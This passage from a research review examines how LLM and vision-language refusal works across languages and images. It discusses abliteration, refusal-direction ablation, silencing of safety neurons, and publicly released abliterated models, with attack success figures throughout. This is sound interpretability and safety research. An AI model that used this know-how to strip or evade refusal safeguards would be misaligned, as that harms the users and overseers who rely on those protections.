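A more plausible version is that harmful prompts in Bashkir barely activate refusal. Differences in topic and wording would then dominate the estimate, and collecting more prompts of the same kind would not help.

The estimate might also capture harm detection instead of refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages, and found that its refusal direction is almost at right angles to its harm-detection direction at every layer. If Qwen is similar, and it detects harm in Bashkir without refusing, a direction estimated from Bashkir would mostly reflect harm detection, and ablating it would leave refusal largely intact.

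Even the recognition of harm may be weaker in these languages than it first appeared, because Aziz and colleagues found good separation by comparing harmful prompts with ordinary instructions that look nothing like them. Balani and Panda (2026) ran this kind of test with a harder comparison in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained a linear classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's activations for English prompts and applied it to nine other languages. They used the same measure of separation, on which chance is 0.5.

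With ordinary harmless prompts, the classifier scored at least 0.977 in every language. With XSTest, whose safe prompts are worded like harmful requests, the score stayed at 0.96 or above in French, Spanish and Mandarin, but fell to 0.79 in Telugu and Swahili and 0.56 in Amharic. Results on a second model, Aya Expanse 8B, were similar. PolyRefuse also uses ordinary harmless prompts, so its difference in means in a low-resource language could largely reflect wording.

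Bad translation could also explain the differences between languages, so Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English to check. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese came back about equally close to the originals, but the classifier lost 0.208 in Telugu, compared with 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. This is evidence against bad translation as the explanation, but it is not conclusive, because many XSTest prompts depend on English double meanings, and a score based on matching characters may stay high when a translation loses them. Balani and Panda also found that the classifier tended to lose more in languages whose words split into more tokens, but with only nine languages they could not separate this from the effect of scarce training data.

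Ivanova may also have measured the Bashkir direction at the wrong depth. It is most similar to the English direction later in the network than where the English direction works best, and the Tajik direction is most similar earlier. Extracting each direction at the depth where it is most similar to the English one, then ablating it, would test this. Estimating an English direction from only 21 refused prompts would show how much a small sample degrades the estimate. Ivanova reports neither experiment.

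None of these explanations accounts well for the rise in refusals when the Bashkir direction is ablated in Bashkir. Ablating a direction unrelated to refusal should have little effect, but WildGuard labelled about 90 more responses as refusals. The ablation hardly changed refusal in English, so it probably did not damage the model generally. It may have removed something the model needs to understand Bashkir, and WildGuard may have counted some of the confused replies as refusals.

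### One model and machine-translated prompts

Ivanova's results come from a single 2024 model, which matters because the Yoruba direction behaved differently across models. The confidence intervals account only for variation from the choice of test prompts, not from the choice of model or translation.

Google's translation service translated all the prompts. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of any of the three languages, checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident in the Bashkir prompts. A prompt that loses its harmful meaning in translation raises the starting compliance rate, because answering it is no longer a failure. It also contaminates the set of harmful prompts used to estimate the direction. Poor translation could therefore partly explain why Bashkir did worse than Tajik. It is less of a concern for Belarusian, where ablating the English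 direction raised the share of successful attacks from 0.16 to 0.91.

The larger difficulty is that the languages with the least refusal, Bashkir and Tajik, also have the least data of any kind. A model that rarely refuses in Bashkir probably also understands Bashkir poorly. To separate the effects of little safety training and poor comprehension, researchers would have to add safety training in such a language and see whether its refusal direction began to transfer.

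### Retraining refusal in one language at a time

The closest study to that experiment started with abliterated models, meaning models whose refusal had been removed. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* introduced RefusEU, a dataset of harmful prompts in 12 European languages. Each prompt is paired with a refusal and an abliterated model's answer. The researchers used direct preference optimization to train publicly available abliterated Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to prefer the refusals. They then measured attack success, the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful response, on 1,400 test prompts per language.

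The starting point is itself useful evidence because it comes from saved weights. Attack success averaged 3.0% on the original 70B model and 67.9% on the abliterated copy. It rose steeply in all 12 languages but unevenly, to 88.9% in Polish and only 49.8% in German. The researchers did not make the edit and do not say which language was used to find the refusal direction.

Training on 2,889 English examples restored much of the refusal in every language. Average attack success fell from 59.4% to 2.5% on the 8B model and from 67.9% to 5.1% on the 70B model. The 70B model's remaining failures were concentrated in a few languages. Its attack success rate was 0.05% in English but 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian, where the original model's rates were 2.4% and 7.4%.

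Training on English examples alone cut attack success in Slovenian from 73.3% to 19.8%. The researchers conclude that English training is not enough, which is fair if the aim is to protect users who write in Slovenian, but the size of the transfer is more striking as evidence about mechanisms.

Training on all 12 languages reduced the 70B average to 0.5%, but used 12 times as many examples. NASK, the Polish research institute behind the dataset, says on its project page that this balanced mixture worked best for both model sizes. The published results contradict that for the 8B model, where the average was 3.5% with the balanced mixture, 2.5% with English alone and 2.1% with the 11 other languages.

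The researchers also trained the 8B model on each language separately. The results initially appear similar to Ivanova's, in that training on English transferred well to other languages and training on a less-resourced language transferred poorly. After training on English, attack success was at most 6.2% in any language. After training on Latvian, it was 8.1% in Latvian but 35.0% in English and 33.0% in Polish.

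But the raw rates are misleading here too, because the abliterated model's starting rates ranged from 26.2% in German to 79.0% in Polish. Relative to those starting rates, Latvian training eliminated between 53% and 75% of successful attacks in each of the other 11 languages tested, while English training eliminated at least 89%.

This complicates the view that transfer depends on safety training. All the single-language runs used the same number of examples, each with a refusal as the preferred response, so a shortage of refusals cannot explain why training in Latvian transferred poorly. A likelier reason is how well the model already knew Latvian. The researchers also suggest that refusal spreads more easily between related languages. Training in Slovak did leave attack success slightly lower in Czech than in Slovak. But training in Latvian eliminated the same share of successful attacks,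 57%, in German as in Lithuanian, its closest relative in the set.

The 8B results are also harder to trust because, after English-only training, the model answered harmful Slovak prompts in Slovak only 23% of the time and German ones in German 45% of the time. It may have learned a stock refusal, probably in English, that it gives whatever the language of the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b similarly refused almost everything in the test, nearly always in English, without any retraining. The 8B Llama model also got worse at ordinary tasks in the less-resourced languages, where its average correctness score fell from 2.05 to 1.14 on a five-point scale, so some of the drop in attack success may reflect lost ability. The 70B model almost always replied in the language of the prompt, which makes its results easier to trust, including the gaps in Slovak and Slovenian.

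*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* measured only what the models wrote, so its results don't show whether retraining rebuilt the direction that abliteration removed or produced refusal in some other way.

### Exploratory evidence from sparse autoencoders

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B across eight languages. For each language, they picked the five features that best predicted harmful responses, the five that best predicted harmless ones (including refusals), and the five that best identified the language.

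In Llama and Qwen, the safety features and the language features wrote in similar directions in the late layers, where the safety signal was strongest, while in Gemma they remained largely separate. The overlap meant that switching off safety features sometimes changed the language of the answer as well as its harmfulness. This difference between models is another possible reason why the Yoruba direction transferred better on Gemma, and it suggests that Ivanova's results on Qwen may not hold for every model family. Gemma also refuses more often in Yoruba, which could also explain the better transfer, and the existing experiments do not separate the two explanations.

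The study is exploratory, and its feature comparisons are weak evidence against a shared refusal direction. A direction can combine many features, so two languages could share one even if their top five features were entirely different. For example, the safety features for English were the least similar to those of the other languages, yet the English direction transfers at least as well as any other that researchers have tested. None of the eight languages has as little data as Bashkir or Tajik, where the disagreement about transfer is greatest.

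## The case that vision-language models refuse through their text components

A request in Thai or Bashkir enters a model through the same embedding table as a request in English. An image goes through a separate network that was trained to recognise pictures and usually not to refuse requests, but the answer still comes from the language model, which was trained to refuse using text.

### How an image reaches the language model

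A vision-language model first cuts an image into small patches. A vision encoder, usually a transformer, turns the patches into vectors that describe their contents. A small network called a projector then converts these into vectors that the language model can use, with the same length as word embeddings. The model places them in the sequence beside the words of the prompt. Its attention and MLP blocks then handle image and word positions in the same way, and the vector at the last token of the prompt can include information from both.

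Developers make an adapted model by attaching an encoder and a projector to an existing language model and training the combination further. A natively multimodal model learns from text and images together from much earlier in training. In both, a single stack of layers, the text decoder, produces the answer.

In an adapted model, the language model can already refuse, and further training teaches the projector to convert pictures into a form the language model can use. If the projector turns a photograph of a bomb into something close to the word "bomb", the existing refusal mechanism should respond to it, so the model doesn't need a second one for images.

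Early models only partly fit this account. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that LLaVA 7B, an adapted model, gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of the prompts in one test set when the images were included, but only 5.5% when captions replaced the images. Blank images and random noise also made models less safe, so the content of the picture cannot be the whole cause.

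Models seem to keep the ability to refuse in such cases. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on prompts it refused as text. The model refused only 16% of them once an image was attached. Adding an image shifts the decoder's activations in a fairly consistent direction, and subtracting that shift at one layer raised refusal to 62%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect.

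### How Li and colleagues searched for safety neurons

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual units behind refusals of text and those behind refusals of images, and compared the two sets. They studied ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Six are adapted: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three sizes of Qwen3-VL and two of InternVL3.5. They class the other four as natively multimodal: Qwen3.5-9B, its thinking variant, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Gemma-4-31B.

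A neuron here is one number in the output of one component, such as an attention block or part of an MLP block, at one layer. Each model has about a million. A safety neuron is one whose activation has been shown to cause refusal. Testing every neuron individually would take too long, so Li and colleagues first narrowed the search with linear classifiers, known as probes. They trained the probes on activations to distinguish harmful requests that a model refused from harmless ones that it answered, using only requests of these two kinds. This left about 2,000 candidate neurons per model.

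Li and colleagues argue that labelling examples by the model's response makes the probe detect refusal instead of harmful subject matter. That claim seems too strong. All the refused examples are harmful and all the answered ones are harmless, so a neuron that only responds to mentions of weapons could pass the screen.

The causal test that follows is better at excluding such neurons. The researchers ran harmful requests through the model while holding one candidate neuron at its average value for harmless requests. They measured the effect on P, the probability that the first token of the answer is one that opens a stock refusal:

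ΔP = P(original model) − P(neuron held at its harmless average).

Disturbing almost any neuron changes this probability slightly. The researchers therefore applied the same treatment to 300 control neurons that had not passed the screen, and expressed each candidate's effect relative to theirs:

Z = (average ΔP for the candidate − average ΔP for the controls) / standard deviation for the controls.

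A candidate counted as a safety neuron only if Z remained significant after a correction for the number of neurons tested.

A single search would miss some neurons because of self-repair, the tendency of other parts of a network to take over when one part stops working. A backup neuron may do little while the main ones are active, so silencing it alone has no visible effect. Li and colleagues ran three rounds of searching, silencing all the neurons they had confirmed so far before each repeat. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in successive rounds. Across the ten models, the first round accounted for between 38% and 78% of the final set.

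Self-repair could also make abliteration less effective. Young suggests that models that compensate more strongly would keep more of their refusal after the same edit, but did not measure this. After a complete weight orthogonalization, any repair would have to use a different direction, because no later layer can write along the removed one.

Li and colleagues searched for visual neurons using 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless images. They paired every image with the same neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown, so the text gave no clue to whether the image was harmful. They also searched one more type of component than they had for text, which should have made visual neurons easier to find.

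### What the models refuse before any intervention

Li and colleagues built a second set, ViSafe-Eval, from 472 harmful requests to test whether refusals depend on the text or the image. They combined three types of question with eight image conditions. The question was the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or the neutral request for steps. The image was absent, blank, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful scene, or a picture of the harmful request in print, in handwriting or as a poster. This gives 24 combinations for each request and about 11,300 prompts per model.

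When the question was harmful, the image usually made little difference, and five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time in every condition. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of harmful requests without an image and 76.9% with a harmful image, and Qwen3-VL-2B was stricter with any image, even a blank one.

With the neutral question, individual models refused between 10% and 93% of harmful scenes. Every model refused more often when the picture contained the request in writing. InternVL3.5-8B, for instance, refused 57.8% of the harmful scenes and 89.2% of the printed requests. Li and colleagues conclude that the model reads the words in the picture, which activate the refusal mechanism for text.

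That is plausible, but a written request states what the user wants, while the model has to infer it from a photograph. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how explicit the harm is, rather than whether it is presented as text or an image. Li and colleagues also kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models had refused as plain text, which favours text in the comparison.

### Silencing the text and visual neurons

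The searches found 48 to 130 text safety neurons per model, 88 on average, and 0 to 9 visual ones. Li and colleagues silenced each set by holding its neurons at their average activations on harmless requests. The table gives refusal rates before silencing and the changes afterwards in percentage points. The figures for harmful requests are averages over all eight image conditions.

| Model | Text / visual neurons | Harmful request: refused before | Text neurons silenced | Harmful image, neutral question: refused before | Text neurons silenced | Visual neurons silenced |
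|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 / 1 | 84.8% | −72.0 | 62.1% | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 / 4 | 93.0% | −87.0 | 56.3% | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 / 3 | 98.3% | −11.1 | 89.2% | −14.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 / 1 | 97.0% | −27.0 | 88.7% | −25.6 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 / 9 | 98.3% | −8.0 | 93.4% | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 / 8 | 97.9% | −40.0 | 50.8% | −9.2 | +5.3 |
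| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 / 5 | 88.3% | −43.1 | 57.8% | −13.6 | −2.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 / 9 | 89.3% | −48.9 | 55.4% | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 / 0 | 98.4% | −26.7 | 89.1% | −26.4 | none found |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 / 0 | 72.5% | −65.0 | 10.4% | +0.2 | none found |

Silencing the text neurons reduced refusal of harmful requests by 43 points on average, and refusal of harmful images paired with a neutral question by 20. The second result is the best evidence for a shared mechanism, because Li and colleagues found these neurons using text alone, yet silencing them also reduced refusals when the only harmful content was in an image. General damage to the models is an unlikely explanation, because accuracy on MMLU changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

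The reductions behind these averages vary widely, from 8 to 87 points for harmful requests, so it helps to compare the share of refusals removed in each model. In Gemma-4-31B, silencing the text neurons removed 27% of refusals of harmful requests and 30% of refusals of harmful images. The share was also at least as large for images as for requests in Qwen3.5-9B and the two larger Qwen3-VL models, as one would expect if both kinds of refusal use the same neurons. But in Qwen3-VL-2B, silencing them removed 94% of refusals for harmful requests and only 47% for images.

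Li and colleagues call the text neurons the dominant refusal pathway, and silencing them had a larger effect than silencing anything else in the study. But no model lost more than half of its refusals of harmful images when these neurons were silenced. The remaining refusals could depend on text neurons that the search missed, since many refusals of harmful requests survived too, or on something specific to images.

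The effects were also smaller on other text prompts. Refusal fell by 9 to 33 points on held-out prompts from the sources used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on Do-Not-Answer, a separate set of harmful questions. The ViSafe-Eval requests were selected because most models refuse them, so their refusal rates had further to fall. Seven of the eight conditions behind the larger figure also include an image, which may make refusals easier to remove.

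The two versions of Qwen3.5-9B showed opposite patterns. In the standard model, silencing the text neurons hardly affected refusal of harmful requests but cut refusal of harmful images by 32.7 points. In the thinking variant, which writes out its reasoning before answering, refusal fell by 40.0 points for harmful requests and 9.2 for images. The thinking variant refused far fewer images to begin with, but silencing the neurons also removed a smaller share of those refusals, 18% against 35% in the standard model. Li and colleagues searched each model separately, so the difference may come partly from which neurons they found. The causal test also measures only the first token, which in a thinking model may be part of the reasoning rather than the answer. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused too few harmful images for its result to be informative.

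Silencing the visual neurons had no consistent effect on refusal of harmful images, which rose in six of the eight models that had any such neurons and fell in the other two. But on held-out images from the set used to find the neurons, silencing them cut refusal by 2.8 to 40.0 points. The 40-point drop came from silencing a single neuron in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Li and colleagues think that these neurons respond to surface features of the detection set, which took 82.5% of its harmful images from a single source. A model can therefore depend heavily on very few neurons to refuse one kind of image, even if those neurons have little effect on its refusal of others.

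The search may also have undercounted visual neurons, because a test based on the first token barely detects a refusal that comes after a description of the picture. This might help explain why the search found no visual safety neurons in Gemma-4-31B, even though the model refused more than 90% of the harmful detection images.

Other searches have found more overlap between text and images. *SafeNexus* (2026) identified safety neurons separately for each type of input and kept those that appeared in every set. It reports that these neurons matter for safety across input types and that masking them does little harm to general ability. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) found that languages with more safety neurons had lower attack success rates, whether the risk came mainly from the text or from the image. These results are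 hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' nearly empty visual sets, but different criteria for a safety neuron could explain the disagreement. The results are still compatible with the more important finding that some neurons serve both kinds of refusal.

### Losing the refusal phrase or losing the decision

An intervention can stop a model from saying "I cannot help with that" without making it help. The model might change the subject or give only warnings. A metric that counts stock refusal phrases would score either response as a successful attack.

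Li and colleagues checked for the problem by measuring refusal in two ways. One was a search for 17 common refusal phrases. The other used GPT-4o as a judge, with instructions to count evasions and bare warnings as refusals. They then compared the two falls:

ratio = fall in refusals according to the judge / fall in refusals according to the phrase search.

A ratio near 1 suggests that the model has lost the decision to refuse, while a ratio near 0 suggests that it has mainly lost the usual wording.

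On Do-Not-Answer, silencing the text neurons in Qwen3-VL-2B reduced refusals by 22.5 points according to the phrase search and 21.0 points according to the judge. In Gemma-4-31B, it reduced them by 23.5 points according to the phrase search but only 2.0 according to the judge, so nearly all of the drop in the phrase search came from Gemma wording its refusals differently.

The ratio also depends on the prompts. On the text-only ViSafe-Eval requests, Gemma's ratio was 0.97, so the neurons did affect its decisions there. Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest ratio on that set, 0.09, followed by its thinking variant at 0.13. Li and colleagues conclude that the neurons affect the decisions of the other eight models, but Qwen3-VL-32B was among these with a ratio of only 0.37, so more than half of its measured fall was probably a change of wording.

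The results in the table above come from the judge, so lost phrasing does not inflate them in the same way, but they depend on the accuracy of that one judge. Lost phrasing is a more serious problem for the study's other main claim, which relies on the phrase search alone.

### Five directions for text and fifty for images

Li and colleagues also claim that text safety occupies about five directions in a model's activations, and visual safety at least fifty. If so, removing a single direction would be a poor way to stop a model from refusing images.

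They used a method called generalized eigenvalue decomposition, which ranks directions by how well they separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. They ran it separately for text and for images, and removed the top *k* directions from the activations at one layer:

x' = x − (v₁·x)v₁ − … − (vₖ·x)vₖ.

With *k* = 1 this is ordinary directional ablation. If the directions are at right angles to each other, the formula removes everything along any of them. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Li and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives changes in refusal in percentage points, and the "net" columns subtract the effect of the random directions.

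| Directions removed | Text | Random | Text, net | Images | Random | Images, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −33 | −7 | −26 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −4 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −5 | −40 | −13 | −27 |
| 20 | −6 | −2 | −4 | −37 | −15 | −22 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −4 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

The text half of the claim, that text refusal occupies five directions, rests on the effect of removing directions levelling off after five. But refusal falls by only five to seven points, which leaves nearly all refusals in place. If text refusal occupied those five directions, removing them should have removed most of it. Text refusal in this model can be removed, since silencing 105 neurons cut refusal of harmful requests by 72 points. More likely, the directions that best separate harmful from harmless text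 are not the ones that control refusal, or later layers restored the signal after its removal at a single layer.

The image half of the argument is weaker still. Removing one direction cut refusal by 30 points, and removing fifty cut it by 53, the maximum. Much of that increase also appears when the directions are random. After subtracting the effect of random directions, removing one direction cuts refusal by 25 points and removing fifty cuts it by 28. Li and colleagues argue that the asymmetry survives this adjustment because the net effect grows from 22 points at five directions to 28 at fifty, but this leaves out the 25-point effect of removing just one. In this model, the part of visual refusal that the method can remove looks close to one-dimensional.

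Results from the other models are mixed. In GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, removing five text directions cut refusal by 48 points and removing fifty cut it by 52. This supports a compact text mechanism, but in only one model. For images, removing fifty directions instead of five increased the effect from 7 to 42 points in Qwen3-VL-2B, from 4 to 19 in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 13 to 22 in Qwen3-VL-32B. The researchers report no control with random directions for these models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the effect of random directions grew by 14 points over the same range. If the others are similar, there is clear evidence only in Qwen3-VL-2B that visual refusal is spread over many directions.

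The large effect of a single image direction might not extend to harmful images from other sources. The image tests apparently used the detection images, and a single neuron that had removed 40 points of refusal on those images did not reduce refusal on the others.

Even if visual refusal is spread over many neurons, it may depend on one direction. Suppose 1,000 neurons each add 0.01 along a refusal direction, for a total of 10, and the model refuses when the total is above 5. Silencing any one neuron lowers the total only to 9.99, so a test like Li and colleagues' would identify none of them, but weight orthogonalization would remove the entire total at once. The scarcity of visual safety neurons is therefore weak evidence that visual refusal would survive abliteration.

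### Weight edits and image tests

No study appears to have applied weight orthogonalization to a vision-language model and then measured its refusals of harmful images. Edited vision-language models are easy to find, but their makers seem to test them on text. The Hugging Face user DreamFast reports in *Qwen3-VL-4b-Heretic* that an edit raised compliance from 30.8% to 100% on 400 harmful text requests. The edit left the vision encoder unchanged. Another user, huihui-ai, notes in *Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct-abliterated* that the edit covered only the text part of the model. Young edited Gemma-4-31B, which also accepts images, and tested it with text prompts.

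The nearest equivalent removes neurons instead of a direction. *NeuroStrike* (2025) found that pruning safety neurons identified from text alone made Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL substantially more likely to comply with malicious image inputs. These inputs included harmful requests converted into pictures, as well as images that were themselves unsafe. The result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding for text neurons and suggests that a permanent change derived from text can weaken refusals of images.

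In the closest test of a refusal direction, Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026) intervened on a running model. *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?* describes how they estimated a difference in means from text prompts and used it to intervene in the decoder of a Llama vision model. Compliance with harmful text accompanied by adversarial images rose from 3.4% to 61.6%, compared with 2.4% when they used a random direction. They also estimated directions from harmful and harmless images and removed them in the vision encoder, the projector and the layers that combine images and text, but none of these interventions produced a comparable rise.

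This supports the view that refusal happens in the text decoder, at least when the prompt contains harmful text. Researchers separately dispute whether text directions also control refusal when only the image is harmful. Han and colleagues also went further than ablation. They subtracted several times the component along the direction, which reverses its sign instead of setting it to zero, so an orthogonalized model might comply less often. Other researchers apply text directions to images as a defence, as in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), but they too steer a running model instead of editing its weights.

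An edit confined to the language model would also leave in place any part of the projector's output that lies along the refusal direction. Han and colleagues' projector experiments do not show how much this matters, because they removed a direction estimated from images rather than text. Researchers could test this by orthogonalizing two copies of a model, one with the projector's output included and one without, and giving both the same harmful images.

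## The case that harm shown in images is handled differently

Vision-language models refuse harmful photographs much less reliably than harmful text. Li and colleagues tested ten models on harmful images paired with harmless questions, and nine of them refused fewer than 26% of the images. Images and text may share a refusal mechanism that images rarely activate. Alternatively, image refusals may depend partly on something that a direction estimated from text misses. An edit derived from text would then leave many of those refusals in place.

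### Strengthening image refusals with a text direction

In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, researchers at the University of Trento estimated refusal directions entirely from text and used them to make five models refuse more unsafe images. They began by steering three of the models with

x' = x + α(r·x)r,

where r is the text refusal direction, scaled to length one. At α = 1 this doubles the component that an activation already has along r. An input that leans towards refusal moves further that way, and one that leans away moves further away.

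The researchers asked the models to caption safe and unsafe images and counted stock refusal phrases. At most layers, steering made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the text direction carries over to pictures. But steering also made the models refuse many safe images. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the steered model refused 96.4% of them.

The researchers traced this to an offset that all images share. They measured how well the direction tells the two kinds of image apart:

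separation = mean cosine(unsafe images, r) − mean cosine(safe images, r).

The result was close to zero in Gemma 3 and only slightly higher in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Safe and unsafe images both leaned strongly towards refusal, apparently because any image adds a component along r regardless of its content.

To estimate the offset, the researchers gave each model plain images in random colours and averaged the activations. They subtracted this average before measuring an input's component along r. Suppose the plain images average 6 along r, a safe photograph has 5, an unsafe one has 8, and the model refuses above 9. Doubling the raw values gives 10 and 16, so the model refuses both. After subtraction the values are −1 and 2. The corrected method leaves inputs with negative values alone, so the safe photograph stays at 5. If it adds the remaining 2 to the unsafe photograph's 8, the total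 is 10 and the model refuses.

The full method also uses text data to choose a layer for each model, and it limits the size of the push. The table shows its results with and without the subtraction. MMMU-Pro is a test of college-level questions about images. Before steering, the models refused at most 0.5% of the safe images.

| Model | Unsafe images refused, unsteered | Offset left in | Offset subtracted | Safe images refused, offset left in | Offset subtracted | MMMU-Pro accuracy, unsteered | Offset subtracted |
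|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 26.4% | 43.3% | 4.0% | 1.3% | 26.5% | 26.6% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 97.1% | 68.1% | 99.2% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% | 72.8% | 70.4% | 63.9% | 10.3% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 97.9% | 78.5% | 14.8% | 2.2% | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 66.4% | 51.1% | 5.3% | 0.6% | 35.6% | 24.5% |

Molmo2 shows the effect of the offset most clearly. Steering made it refuse nearly everything until the offset was subtracted, after which it refused 68.1% of unsafe images and 7.3% of safe ones. Averaging as few as eight coloured images worked about as well as averaging 128.

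Accuracy held up on four models, but on Qwen3.5 it fell by almost a third on MMMU-Pro and from 50.8% to 38.2% on the related MMMU test. The researchers describe the over-refusal that caused this drop as modest, which seems like an understatement. The steered model refused only 0.6% of safe images in the captioning test, so the drop in accuracy would have been hard to predict from that test.

The method also raised refusal of unsafe videos paired with harmless prompts, from 28.8% to 88.2% on Qwen3-VL and from 26.2% to 78.2% on Qwen3.5, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% on InternVL3.5.

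In a further test, LLaVA 1.5 13B refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text prompts available for estimating its refusal direction, but steering with that estimate still raised refusal of unsafe images by 28.1 percentage points. The Bashkir direction probably came from a similar number of refused prompts, so this is further evidence that a small sample alone does not explain why that direction failed. However, the model and the type of intervention were different.

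### Why inducing refusal does not test removal

With α = −1, the steering formula above becomes x − r(r·x), which is directional ablation. The Trento researchers reported only positive values of α because they wanted safer models. They showed that the text direction is enough to make a model refuse images, but not that it is necessary.

A steering experiment can suggest that a refusal direction transfers completely from text to images, even when a model with that direction ablated would still refuse harmful images. Suppose a model adds up an activation's components along two perpendicular directions, r and q, and refuses when the total exceeds 5. Text mainly activates r, while pictures mainly activate q. Adding 6 along r makes the model refuse a harmless picture that has no component along either direction. But an abliterated copy, with r removed, would still refuse a harmful picture with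 1 along r and 6 along q, because the remaining 6 is above the threshold.

Molmo2 refused 0.2% of unsafe images before steering, so there was almost no refusal behavior for an ablation to remove.

Complete ablation removes everything along r, so the shared offset alone would not protect a model from it. But a weight edit confined to the language model would leave in place any part of the offset that is in the projector's output.

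Yin and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much of an image's effect lies outside the text direction. They compared text refusal directions with the average shift that an image causes in the decoder's activations, at three depths in each of five models. The cosine averaged 0.35 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.65. By the formula used earlier for languages, ablating one of two directions with a cosine of 0.35 leaves 1 − 0.35², or about 88%, of the other, so most of the shift would remain after a text-derived ablation. The shift also affects refusal. When they subtracted it in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model refused more.

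The shift carries little information about what a picture shows. Harmless images and images from attack benchmarks moved the activations in similar directions, with cosines between 0.75 and 0.99. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the main difference was that the attack images moved the activations further.

The hardest cases for a text-derived edit may be those where neither the image nor the question is harmful alone. For example, a question about the warmest place to put one's hands and a photograph of an open fire are each harmless, but a literal answer to the two together could cause burns. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, found that the best standard directions detected such combinations almost perfectly, but ablating standard directions either left refusal largely intact or made the model incoherent.

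This result counts against assuming that what works on text will work on images. However, it is not a close test of ordinary abliteration, because the directions came from combined image-and-text examples instead of text prompts, and the models had received extra training to respond safely to such combinations. A direction that controls these refusals may also still exist, even though several estimated directions failed.

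### How weakly harmful images activate refusal

In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined requests whose harm is clear only from the image. In their pilot test, 98.3% of responses were safe when the text stated the harm, compared with 53.3% when the image showed it.

The researchers read 200 unsafe responses from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37%, the model gave no sign of having registered the dangerous element in the image. In the other 63%, it responded to that element but missed its implications for safety, for example by recognising a firearm and then giving advice on swapping its parts. Failures of vision therefore explain only a minority of these responses.

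Xiao and colleagues paired each unsafe image with two prompts that had the same intent, one explicitly harmful and one innocuously worded, and compared the models' internal activations. In both Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B, the paired inputs had similar positions on an axis for general meaning, but the explicit wording moved the activations much further towards refusal on a second axis.

The researchers attribute this to how little the model attends to the risky parts of a picture. At the layers most involved in refusal, 16.23% of the model's attention to text went to harmful words, while 2.98% of its attention to the image went to tokens with harmful content. These shares aren't directly comparable, because an image can take up hundreds of tokens and a question only a few dozen, so one harmful word may be a much larger fraction of its prompt than a harmful object is of its picture. The shares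 also don't show what would happen if the model attended more to the object.

Their steering experiment is more informative. They took the average activation for harmful text that the model had refused and subtracted the average for risky image requests that it had answered. Adding this difference to the model's activations on the risky image requests made refusal more likely. At some layers, it had a much larger effect on these requests than on ordinary questions about pictures.

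This resembles the pattern in low-resource languages, where adding the refusal direction still causes refusals, but harmful prompts do not shift the model's activations far enough along it. If the same explanation holds for images, the model rarely refuses them because the signal is weak, and it may use the same direction as for text when it does refuse. That would favour the text-component view, but confirming it would require ablating the direction on images that the unedited model refuses.

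### What an irrelevant image does to refusal

If attaching any image changes refusal, comparing text prompts with harmful images mixes the effect of having an image with the effect of the harm it shows. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, isolated the first effect by adding the same blank white picture to every request and leaving the text unchanged.

The blank picture made three of four commercial models refuse more harmless requests that sound risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on these requests rose from 12% to 63%, GPT-4o mini's from 12% to 46%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 11% to 34%. The fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, barely changed. Refusals of neutral requests also barely changed, except on Flash-Lite, where they rose from 1% to 14%. The blank picture seems to have lowered the threshold for refusal, which mainly affects requests already close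 to it.

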